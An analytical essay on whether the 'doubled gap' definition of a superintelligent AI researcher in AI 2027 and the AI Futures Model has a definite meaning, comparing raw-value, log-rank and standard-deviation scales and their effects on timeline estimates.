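# Can Research Ability Be Placed on One Scale Spanning Median Humans, Top Scientists and AIs?

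## The question and the concepts it needs

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often describe future systems by their distance from human researchers. One example is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), a hypothetical AI whose lead over the top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one. The median researcher is the person in the middle of a stated group, such as the research staff of one AI company, and the top researcher is the best person in that group. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) used the SIAR as a milestone in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The forecast's successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps the doubled gap. Both also define artificial superintelligence by a doubled gap, but across virtually all cognitive tasks rather than AI research alone.

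Older definitions did not use numbers. In a 1965 passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Readers can understand "far surpass" without a unit, but "twice as far" requires one, or at least a rule for telling when one gap in skill is double another.

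The rule matters because the forecasts use the gap in their calculations. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed a series of milestones, estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each to the next, and then adjusted for the speedup from AI. One milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the job of the best human AI researcher, and a later one is the SIAR. They guessed that humans without AI help or more training compute would need 19 years to get from the first to the second, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. With AI help, their median dates for the two milestones were only four months apart. If "twice the gap" has no definite meaning, the SIAR is not a definite level of ability, and neither the 19 years nor the four months is an estimate of the time needed to reach one.

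The forecast dates are also close now. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and they therefore called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. One of their methods extends the recent growth of AIs' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments in a straight line, which reaches the SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. A straight line assumes that a step of skill near the median researcher is the same size as a step near the top one. Other methods are not obviously more reliable. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* says that forecasters who extrapolate computing power must still rely on "vibes" to decide how much of it would match the world's best AI researchers.

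The doubled gap takes three things for granted, and any one of them could be false while the other two are true.

- **Is research skill one dimension?** If one physicist has the better intuition and another the better mathematics, there may be no fact about which of them is ahead overall, let alone by how much.
- **Does it have units in which gaps can be multiplied?** A tennis club's ladder puts every member in order. It does not show whether the champion is twice as far above the third player as the third is above the tenth.
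- **Can humans and AIs share the scale?** Decathlon points work well enough for comparing athletes. A motorcycle would win the 1,500 metres and could not enter the pole vault, and its points total would not mean much.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members could not agree even on what measurement is. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes to the numbers would leave the scale as useful as before.

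An ordinal scale gives only order. The usual example is mineral hardness, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one, and any other numbers that rose in the same order would work equally well. An interval scale also makes differences comparable. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But its zero point was chosen by convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one length is twice another. The textbook *Introductory Statistics* makes the same point about tests, where a person who scores 30 has twice as much of the attribute as a person who scores 15 only if a score of zero means having none of it.

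It would be easy to conclude that the SIAR needs a ratio scale, and so a person with zero research skill to start counting from. It doesn't. Stevens noted that no calendar date is double another date, yet one *period* between dates can be double another. The SIAR compares gaps in the same way. Write *m* for the skill of the median researcher, *t* for the top researcher and *a* for the AI. The claim is then

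(*a* − *t*) / (*t* − *m*) = 2.

This ratio stays the same if we add a constant to all three skills or multiply all three by the same positive number, so an interval scale is enough.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of scores, so it can't be used to compare the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose a test gives the median researcher 10 points, the top researcher 40 and an AI 100. The AI's lead over the top researcher is 60 points, double the top researcher's 30-point lead over the median. If we take logarithms of the same scores, the order stays the same, but the AI's lead is now about two thirds of the top researcher's. If the scores are only ordinal, neither ratio is more correct than the other.

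Stevens placed intelligence between the ordinal and interval kinds, writing that psychologists usefully assess it on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". He did not want to forbid averages and similar statistics on such scales, because they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. His classification has had critics ever since, and in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected to designers of statistical software using it as a guide without answering those criticisms. Their objection concerns the choice of statistical methods and does not support the claim of a doubled gap. A comparison that reverses when the numbers are converted to logarithms needs a reason for preferring one version of the numbers, whether or not one accepts Stevens's four labels.

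AI forecasters already use something close to an interval scale for machines. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) ties that score to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In its forecasting model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of index points. It sets the level at the time of writing to 161 and the growth to 15 points a year. The zero is arbitrary, as with Celsius. This gives AIs a candidate unit, of a sort, but the unit is based on training compute, which human researchers don't have in that sense. The update also says that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

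### Percentiles, standard deviations and distributions

Rank is the easiest information to get about people. A percentile is a rank expressed as a share of a population: someone at the 90th percentile for height is taller than about 90% of the others. Percentiles are poor units of distance. Men's heights have a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, of roughly 7 centimetres. The 60th percentile is therefore less than 2 centimetres above the 50th, while the 99th is nearly 8 centimetres above the 89th.

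Heights fairly closely follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve with most people near the middle and very few far from it. On that curve, one standard deviation (SD) above the middle is about the 84th percentile, two SDs about the 98th and three SDs about the 99.9th. Percentiles can also be converted to SDs, and the AI Futures Project uses this conversion to put AIs and researchers on one scale.

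The backward conversion can be checked with a tape measure for height, but research skill has no such independent measure, so the spacing comes from the normal curve itself. One could convert the ranks of violinists or novelists in the same way and get equally tidy numbers. In a 1959 table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens listed standard scores (scores in units of SDs) among the interval scales, but with a question mark. The top researcher's distance from the median also depends on the size of the group. On a normal curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 SDs above the middle and the best of 10,000 nearly 4, so a larger company's top researcher will typically be further from its median even if it hires from the same pool.

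Many quantities are not distributed like height. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, so each step of one SD in the logarithm multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Incomes are a rough example. If the median income is 30,000 and each SD doubles it, then people one, two and three SDs above the median earn 60,000, 120,000 and 240,000. The steps are equal in SDs and in logarithms, but they add 30,000, 60,000 and 120,000 to income.

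A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total. A lognormal distribution with a wide spread looks much the same in practice. Book sales are an example. A bestseller can easily outsell the median book a thousandfold, and a few titles sell so many copies that the typical book hardly affects the publisher's revenue. Height varies much less, and no man is ten times as tall as the median man. How much the best researchers matter depends on whether researchers differ from each other more as people do in height or as books do in sales, and the answer may be different for what they can do and for what they produce.

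### Skill, output and research taste

A gap in skill can be larger or smaller than the resulting gap in output. If two bakers share an oven that is always full, one who kneads twice as fast as the other will sell few extra loaves. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore specified that the gap between researchers is one of skill on the relevant tasks, "not overall productivity including compute bottlenecks". They estimated the size of this effect for a different milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI better and far faster than the best human at programming for AI research. It might write code about 100 times as fast as a company's staff, but they expected it to make AI software improve only about 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results meant.

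A small lead in skill can also bring a large lead in output. The forum essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein as an example. It argues that he was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at reasoning and at seeing deep connections, yet in 1905 alone he produced special relativity, the light quantum and an explanation of Brownian motion. It concludes that near Einstein's level, slight gains in intelligence yield large gains in what one can do.

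The only evidence is Einstein's career. One reader's comment under the essay argues that someone slightly ahead of everyone else reaches the undiscovered results first and gets credit for all of them, so the career tells us almost nothing about the absolute power of the extra intelligence. Another commenter doubts that raw brainpower set Einstein apart, and points to creativity and a willingness to work on risky or unfashionable problems. If that is right, the example involves more than one kind of skill.

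For AI research, the forecasters separate two kinds of ability. One is carrying out experiments, which includes writing the code, running it and watching for faults. The other is research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and draw the right lessons from the results. In oil exploration, taste belongs to the geologist who decides where to drill, and better taste means more oil found per hole, whereas a better rig crew drills more holes.

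Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AIs to master carrying out research first. Programmers can test whether code works, but it is much harder to judge whether research contributed anything. In the AI Futures Project's later model, what happens once AIs do all the coding depends largely on taste, which the forecasters express as value per experiment. Their median estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the top researcher at 4 to 4.35 times the median one. Such a ratio is meaningful because value per experiment has a true zero. But this measures taste by its results, and a fourfold difference in results need not mean a fourfold difference in the underlying ability.

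### From the village idiot to Einstein

The idea of placing humans and machines on a single line is older than these models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. In his lectures, he replaced this scale with a much longer line that extended far to the right. The mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein were all near its left end, with the last two almost touching.

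Yudkowsky wanted to show that Einstein is not the upper limit of intelligence and that there is no reason to think an AI would stop there. He based the spacing on brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is a much more distant design. He filled the far right of the line with minds from science fiction and admitted that fiction is not evidence.

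The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. A simpler explanation may be that the two had different measures in mind, in which case they could have agreed on every fact about Einstein and still placed him differently. Einstein belongs next to the village idiot if the line measures differences in brain anatomy, but very far away if it measures contributions to physics, where the village idiot scores zero, like the chimpanzee and the mouse.

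Even anatomy is an imprecise measure of the distance between minds. In the comment thread *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, one reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny. Another reader did not accept that intelligence is a single quantity.

The line spread regardless. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a later restatement, describes the gap between the village idiot and Einstein as far smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Like the SIAR definition, this suggestion compares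 a gap between two humans with a gap between a human and a machine, but it ranks the gaps without putting a number on either.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, illustrates the lack of a unit for quality of thinking with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The post gives no obvious way to multiply the quality of thinking by a particular factor, since a mind can be improved in different ways.

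The choice of unit also changes how hard the SIAR milestone looks. If the distance between ordinary and great researchers is as small as Yudkowsky's diagram suggests, an AI that has already covered it might cover twice as much again quite soon. In Hofstadter's drawing that distance is much larger, so the AI would have much further to go. Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval of 2.3 to 380 years is wide enough to include both possibilities.

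## What it means to double a gap in skill

Suppose a company's top researcher is worth six median researchers, and an AI leads the top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher leads the median. If the gap is measured as a difference, it is five, and the AI is worth 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 median researchers. If it is measured as a ratio, it is a factor of six, and the AI is worth 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Forecasters have to choose one of these measures, or find another, before they can say when an AI has crossed the doubled gap.

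### AI 2027's definition

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured gaps in skill as ratios. They took skill to be the value of a researcher's labour, assumed that it follows a lognormal distribution among a company's researchers, and defined the SIAR's lead as "2x greater in log space". Their SAR had to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, and with enough breadth to replace other top researchers whose strengths lie elsewhere. The SIAR has the same speed and number of copies, so the doubled gap refers only to quality.

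Their small survey of AI company staff suggested that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone were at the top researcher's level rather than the median. If we take this to mean that the top researcher is worth 6.25 median ones, doubling the gap in log space means multiplying by 6.25 twice more. The SIAR is then worth about 39 top researchers, or 244 median ones.

The same sentence of the definition also describes the AI's lead as "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median, which is a different quantity. A factor of 6.25 is about 2.64 doublings, and two more make 4.64, so this SIAR is worth only 25 top researchers. If the top researcher is worth *R* medians, doubling the gap in log space gives an SIAR worth *R*² top researchers, while adding two doublings gives one worth 4*R*.

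These agree only when *R* is 4, and for smaller ratios the order reverses. The survey's ratio for research taste alone was 3.25, which gives about 10.6 top researchers in log space and 13 with two extra doublings. The mismatch is probably a slip in the wording, because all the forecast's calculations use the log version. By coincidence, the two versions now give the same result for taste, since in August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave 4 as both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median estimate of the ratio.

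Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in a footnote that they used the logarithm of labour because labour itself would fit the distribution of researchers' abilities worse. They also noted that the lognormal curve fits the lower half of a company's researchers poorly. Judging by salaries, the weakest researcher is much closer to the median than the strongest is, presumably because companies hire only above some cutoff. The two ignored this problem for lack of time. It matters little for the log definition, which uses only the median and top researchers.

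A better argument for logarithms comes from the milestone's purpose. If we double the gap in raw value, a top researcher worth 6.25 medians leads to a SIAR worth 16.75 medians, or 2.7 top researchers. Such a system would be remarkable, but it falls well short of the "vastly better" one that the forecasters had in mind. Logarithms therefore match their intention better, though this doesn't show that equal steps in log value are equal steps in skill.

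### Researchers from parallel Earths

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the 30-fold speed and numbers from the SAR. It now has to supply the research taste that a present-day project would have if all its researchers were as skilled as the top one, using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to take over the project's coding with 5%. The SIAR has the same budgets, and its lead comes from a new procedure:

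1. Imagine drawing endless researchers from whatever process produced the company's real staff, for example by repeating it on parallel Earths.
2. Find the share *p* of these researchers whom the AI surpasses.
3. Convert *p* to SDs with the inverse normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 99.9% becomes 3.09. Call the result *s*.
4. The AI is a SIAR when *s*<sub>SIAR</sub> − *s*<sub>top</sub> = 2(*s*<sub>top</sub> − *s*<sub>median</sub>).

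The median researcher is at zero, so the condition requires the AI to be three times as many SDs above the median as the top researcher.

This procedure has an advantage over AI 2027's because it uses only the order of researchers, so converting their scores to logarithms no longer changes the result. But the normal curve alone then determines the spacing between researchers, regardless of how much their work differs.

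The lookup in the second step also fails for an AI that surpasses every researcher a company could ever hire, which is the very case forecasters need it for. Such an AI has a *p* of exactly 100%, which the inverse normal curve converts to infinity. Imagining parallel Earths postpones the problem by supplying rarer and rarer people, but only up to the limits of human biology. Beyond that, forecasters have to assume how the curve would continue.

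### Greenblatt's two ways to extend the human range

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research starts from his guess that AI software would improve by the equivalent of a millionfold increase in effective compute in the first year after AIs take over AI research. He suggests that each tenfold increase would give three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed and a gain in quality, which he expresses in two ways.

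One was rank, with each tenfold step improving an AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. To extend the scale past first place, Greenblatt imagined extra Earths. The next 20-fold gain makes the AI as good as the best person across 20 Earths, and the one after that makes it as good as the best across 400.

The other was SDs, at about 1.2 per tenfold step. His example was a profession of 2 million people, in which someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th. Someone two SDs above ranks 50,000th, three SDs 2,700th, and four SDs 63rd. Someone five SDs above would be slightly better than the best person alive, six SDs the best of 500 Earths, and seven SDs the best of 400,000. Each additional SD therefore improves a person's rank by a larger factor, sixfold from one SD to two, about 43-fold from three to four, and about 800-fold from six to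 seven.

The rank model and the SD model agree in only a small part of the range. An increase of 1.2 SDs is about a 20-fold gain in rank for someone starting 1.5 SDs above the median, but a smaller gain for someone lower down and a much larger one for someone higher up. Greenblatt gives formulas for the share of people who are still better than the AI. If *E* is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute and *a* is a constant, the share is 10<sup>−*aE*</sup> in the rank model and roughly 10<sup>−(*aE*)²</sup> in the SD model. After six tenfold increases, an AI that began as the equal of the tenth-best AI researcher would match a person rarer than one in 10 trillion in the rank model. In the SD model, it would be about 11 SDs above the median, where the normal curve has fewer than one person in 10<sup>27</sup>.

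Greenblatt preferred SDs overall, though he thought rank might work better near the top humans, because AIs have historically crossed that range more slowly than the SD model predicts. His argument against using rank above the top human level was based on the board game Go. He supposed that the best Go program a very large training run could produce would have 1,000 to 100 million times as much effective compute as the first programs to beat the best human, and he expected it to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

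How strongly this counts against rank depends on where in the 3-to-8 range the true number lies. At 20-fold per step, three steps reach the best player of only 8,000 Earths, which does look far too low, but seven steps reach the best of 1.3 billion. One side of the comparison is also a guess, because nobody has seen how well the best player from a billion Earths would play.

The figure of 1.2 is out of date because it comes from models that newer ones have long surpassed. Greenblatt took the percentiles of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) on exams for humans and converted them to SDs. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT (the American college admission test), 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (the graduate school equivalent), 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 in calculus. He estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, so the gain was about one SD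 per tenfold increase in effective compute. From o1-preview to o1 to o3, OpenAI's models also improved by about one SD each time in programming and mathematics contests, and he thought it plausible that each had about ten times the effective training of the one before.

Two rougher comparisons pulled his estimate up a little. The relation between brain size and IQ suggested 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold step, and the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, suggested 2 to 4. Redwood Research rightly attaches "huge error bars" to the result. The exam gains alone differ almost fourfold, and they measure AIs against people who sit exams, not against researchers.

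### One company, three answers

To compare the rules, suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and the top one counts as one in 1,000, or 3.09 SDs above the median. Suppose also that this person is worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher, which was Lifland's median estimate for research taste until August 2026. If value is lognormal, each additional SD multiplies it by about 1.53.

In raw value, the top researcher is at 3.7 times the median, a lead of 2.7 medians. To double that gap, the AI must lead the top researcher by 5.4 medians, which puts it at 9.1 times the median.

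By rank, one researcher in two is at least as good as the median and one in 1,000 is as good as the top, so top researchers are 500 times rarer. Doubling that gap on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the rarity by 500 twice more, which gives one researcher in 250 million. On a normal curve, such a person is 5.77 SDs above the median, with a value about 11.5 times the median.

If skill is measured in standard deviations, the AI has to be 3 × 3.09 = 9.27 SDs above the median, and its value is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median value.

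| What is doubled | Worth in median researchers | Worth in top researchers | Equally good human researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 9.1 | 2.5 | one in 11 million |
| Logarithm of rank | 11.5 | 3.1 | one in 250 million |
| SDs | 51 | 13.7 | one in 10<sup>20</sup> |

To expect one researcher as good as the SIAR in the bottom row, a company would need to draw from a pool a billion times larger than the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Greenblatt guessed that human variation ends at about 7 to 9 SDs above a profession's median, so such a person may not be possible. For levels this high, he suggested assuming that some underlying quantity explains the differences between people and follows a normal curve, and that more effective compute pushes it further than any human brain could. The calculation still works under that assumption, but the SDs then measure a hypothetical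 quantity that nobody has identified, rather than how rare a person is.

The bar also rises when the company hires, because a larger company's top researcher is typically further above its median. With 10,000 researchers and the top one at 3.72 SDs, the SIAR has to reach 11.2 SDs and be worth about 113 medians, more than twice as much as before, even though no AI or individual researcher has improved.

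The forecasters noticed a similar problem with their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which requires the doubled gap at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the best human with the median professional of a whole field, but fields differ in size and selectivity. The AI Futures Project therefore now uses an imaginary median, the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland used a shorter version with "the median human".

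The size of a doubled gap depends heavily on which median we start from. In an illustration by Redwood Research, an AI company's median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field, and its best few researchers are 4.5 SDs above it. Doubling the gap between the median and these best researchers gives 6 SDs if we use the company's median and 9 if we use the field's. The standardised median removes this problem for ASI, but the SIAR still depends on the staff of one company.

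### When logarithms and SDs agree

In the example, AI 2027's log-space rule also gives 51 medians. When value is lognormal, its logarithm rises by the same amount with every SD, so doubling the gap in SDs also doubles the gap in log value. The two published definitions are then equivalent, apart from the changed requirements for speed and copies.

The SD rule and the log rule give different answers when the distribution has another shape. Suppose the same company still has its top researcher at 3.09 SDs and 3.7 medians, but value follows an ordinary bell curve, as height does. Each SD then adds about 0.87 medians instead of multiplying value by a fixed factor. An AI at 9.27 SDs is worth 9.1 medians, the same as we got by doubling the gap in raw value. The log rule still gives 51.

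If the company instead has a heavier tail, in which every tenfold gain in rank multiplies value by the same factor, that factor must be about 1.62 to fit the median and top researchers. An AI that matches one researcher in 10<sup>20</sup> is then worth about 14,000 median researchers. The log rule still gives 51 because it uses only the median and top researchers.

So the same SD score can stand for 9, 51 or 14,000 median researchers, even though the median and top researchers are identical in all three companies. Data on the people in between could help distinguish the curves. But a company with 1,000 employees has very few people near the top, where the curves start to separate, and none beyond it.

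### What the second gap costs

This ambiguity matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland used their definition to work out how long the milestone would take to reach, as well as to name it. They argued that every doubling of the total human effort put into improving AI software multiplies the value of the AI's labour by a fixed factor. Since the gap from SAR to SIAR is, in log space, twice the gap from an automated median researcher to the SAR, they concluded that crossing it takes twice as many doublings of effort.

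Doublings get more expensive as effort accumulates. The forecasters assumed that reaching an automated median researcher would have taken 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and that humans alone would need another 5 to reach the SAR. Going from 10 to 15 is about 0.58 doublings. Twice that, starting from 15, leads to 33.75, so the second gap costs 18.75 years. This is the source of the 19-year estimate. In general, if *S* is the effort up to the automated median researcher and *h* the human-only time from there to the SAR, the time from SAR to SIAR is

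*T* = (*S* + *h*) × [((*S* + *h*)/*S*)² − 1].

The exponent 2 represents the doubling of the gap. If *h* is 10 years instead of 5, the answer rises to 60 years. The forecasters' 80% interval for *h* runs from 1 to 25 years. For those two values, the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, almost exactly their published interval of 2.3 to 380. The width of the published interval therefore reflects only uncertainty about how long the first gap takes, not about what it means to double it.

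Other rules for doubling the gap change the exponent. If the top researcher is worth 6.25 medians, the "2 doublings more" rule reduces the 19 years to about 16. Doubling the gap in log rank gives about 6 years for a company of 1,000, and doubling it in raw value gives less than 4.

The formula also assumes that a doubling of effort produces as much improvement above the best human as below. The forecasters conceded in a footnote that these returns should technically fall over time, but they expected the effect to be small over short periods. If the returns were half as large in the second gap as in the first, the 19 years would become about 61.

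Greenblatt proposed a way to measure the gap without a curve, by timing how long AIs take to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If that takes two years, another five years' worth of progress at the same rate is 2.5 gaps. Unlike the other rules, this one uses an observed stretch of AI progress as its unit. Redwood Research points out two weaknesses. AIs may improve in quite different ways from those in which humans vary, which would make the human gap an unnatural unit. The measurement also has to be corrected for any speedup from AI help during the crossing. If AIs cross the gap in one year while progress is running at three times its normal rate, the gap is three years long, and five years' worth of normal progress covers only 1.7 gaps. An AI with that much further progress would therefore pass the SIAR mark of two gaps if the gap is two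 years long, but not if it is three.

### Whether a rough marker is enough

One could defend the doubled gap by saying it was meant as a label, not a measurement. The forecasters needed a name for an AI far above the best researcher, and "twice the gap" conveys roughly how far. They also acknowledged that their numbers relied heavily on intuition. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the roughest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

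This defence holds up fairly well for the headline dates in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that SARs would make AI software improve 25 times as fast as humans alone could. For SIARs, they treated the second gap as two more jumps from median to top researcher. They multiplied the speedup by 3.25 for each jump, using the survey's ratio for taste because taste would probably be the bottleneck by then. The two jumps together multiply it by roughly 10, which gives a speedup of 250. Work that would take humans alone 19 years takes about three and a half months as the speedup rises from 25 to 250.

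If we instead double the gap in raw value, with the same ratio of 3.25, the human-only time is about 5 years and the final speedup is about 60. The SIAR arrives about seven weeks after the SAR. A difference of two months hardly matters given that the forecasters' 80% interval for the SIAR ran from May 2027 to 2034.

But the difference is small only because AI help makes progress fast. If the speedup stayed at 5, their estimate for a superhuman coder, the SIAR would be one year away under one rule and nearly four under the other. The ambiguity therefore matters most if progress is slow, and the model is meant partly to predict whether it will be.

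The 250 also relies on a measure of research speed, although the gap is defined as one of skill. The survey asked how much faster research would go in a company full of top researchers, and limits on computing power affect the answer. If scarce computing power holds back such a company, 3.25 understates its researchers' lead in skill, and squaring it understates the second gap even more.

The forecasters used the same unit to estimate the remaining distance to ASI. They guessed that it was 1.5 times the jump from SAR to SIAR, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. Putting this into a similar formula gave a median of 95 human-only years and an interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000, though they said the upper end was probably too high. An error in the size of the first jump grows at each stage because the next jump is estimated as a multiple of it.

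The newer model relies less on the milestones. It calculates the course of AI progress continuously, and the forecasters then read the SIAR off the resulting curve, so a different definition would change where the SIAR falls on the curve but not the curve itself. The AI Futures Project says its calculations for ASI and other general milestones are very rough. To this extent, the rough-marker defence is stronger than it was for AI 2027.

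The calculation still uses the human gap. As Lifland explained to AXRP, the model requires an estimate of how much an AI's research taste improves with each tenfold gain in software efficiency. The forecasters derive this from the ratio between top and median researchers and the speed at which AIs move through that range. If taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress accelerates even without more chips or better coding. Otherwise, each doubling of research speed takes longer than the last.

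Using the median estimates from December 2025, the AI Futures Project found that if only taste improved, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of its simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. The median case is not far from that outcome. On the published figures, with everything else unchanged, doublings would start to get shorter if a top researcher were worth about 5.3 median researchers instead of 3.7.

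## How far apart median and top researchers are

The forecasters have estimated that a top researcher is 3.25 to 6.25 times as valuable as a median one, depending on which skills they counted and when they made the estimate. They based these figures on two small surveys and their own judgement. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the newer model, they wrote that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". There is far more data on programmers and on scientists in general, but none of it measures exactly what the forecasts need.

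### Asking AI company staff

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as its best person rather than its median. Eight people answered, and their median answers were a factor of 6.25 for research as a whole and 3.25 for experiment selection alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for research as a whole before the survey. If the overall factor is the product of the factors for experiment selection and engineering, the factor for engineering is about 1.9.

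Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the median. The 6.25 is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers. Even with a random sample, a 93% confidence interval would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. Friends of the forecasters are not a random sample, and they may share the forecasters' views about how much talent matters.

The question was also about whole companies, whereas the SIAR definition uses the gap between two people. A company's speedup can understate that gap when computing power is scarce. But it could also exceed the gap between any two individuals, because a company staffed only by top researchers would have no weak projects to rescue and fewer botched experiments to repeat.

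The forecasters also had to estimate how much research would speed up if a company replaced its current mixed staff with stars. They assumed that this speedup is half the distance, on a logarithmic scale, between a staff of medians and a staff of stars. Half of a factor of 6.25 on that scale is its square root, 2.5, so today's staff would also be 2.5 times as productive as a staff of medians. Simple averaging gives 5.2 instead. If 1,000 researchers follow a lognormal distribution and the best is 6.25 times as productive as the median, the average researcher is only 1.2 times as productive as the median, and 6.25 divided by 1.2 is about 5.2. The forecasters' 2.5 is reasonable if the best people already raise everyone else's output by deciding what the company works on. But then a good part of a top researcher's value comes from a position that only a few people can hold at once.

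In a later survey by the AI Futures Project, 12 people gave answers covering the median, 90th-percentile and top researchers, which lets us check the assumption that taste is lognormally distributed. If it is, log taste grows as much per SD between the 90th percentile and the top as it does between the median and the top, so the ratio of the first growth rate to the second is 1. The median ratio among respondents was 1.01 for a company with 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one with 100.

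For comparison, a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which every tenfold gain in rank multiplies value by the same factor, gives about 1.27 for a company of 1,000. A bell curve with the top researcher at 3.7 medians gives about 0.73. The respondents' estimates of their colleagues are therefore close to lognormal. It is less clear whether the actual distribution is lognormal, because people who have to guess two ratios may choose numbers that rise smoothly.

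*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste directly. The study recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave each a research problem and 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. An AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so the experts only chose experiments and interpreted the results. On this measure, someone who needs half as much computing time as another person to reach the same score has twice the taste.

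Jaffe and Sherburn found a large variance in human performance. But each of their eight tasks had only about three experts, too few to locate a median and a top researcher, and they used the best attempt on each task as their human baseline. On a normal curve, the best of three people is typically about 0.8 SDs above the middle of the group they come from. Using Lifland's earlier figure of 3.7 times the median for the best of 1,000, the best of three is about 1.4 times the median. The method could replace the surveys if several hundred experts attempted the same problem, though at an average cost of about $9,000 per attempt.

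### What pay can show

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cited salary differences as evidence that researchers differ greatly in taste. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of the best-known researchers at leading AI companies at over $30 million a year. This is more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn and several hundred times a postdoc's pay of about $50,000.

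Epoch AI nevertheless argues that such gaps would appear even if the stars were only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that several weaker workers cannot replace a stronger one. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, little more than 1%, but few people remember who came second.

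AI research meets both conditions. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from its models, and hiring Anna would raise this by 1% while hiring Ben would raise it by 0.9%. Anna is only about 11% better than Ben, but the company can afford to pay her $20 million a year more. It also can't make up the difference by hiring several people like Ben if they would all have the same ideas. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to reach the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good by this count, but nobody else can supply the third insight.

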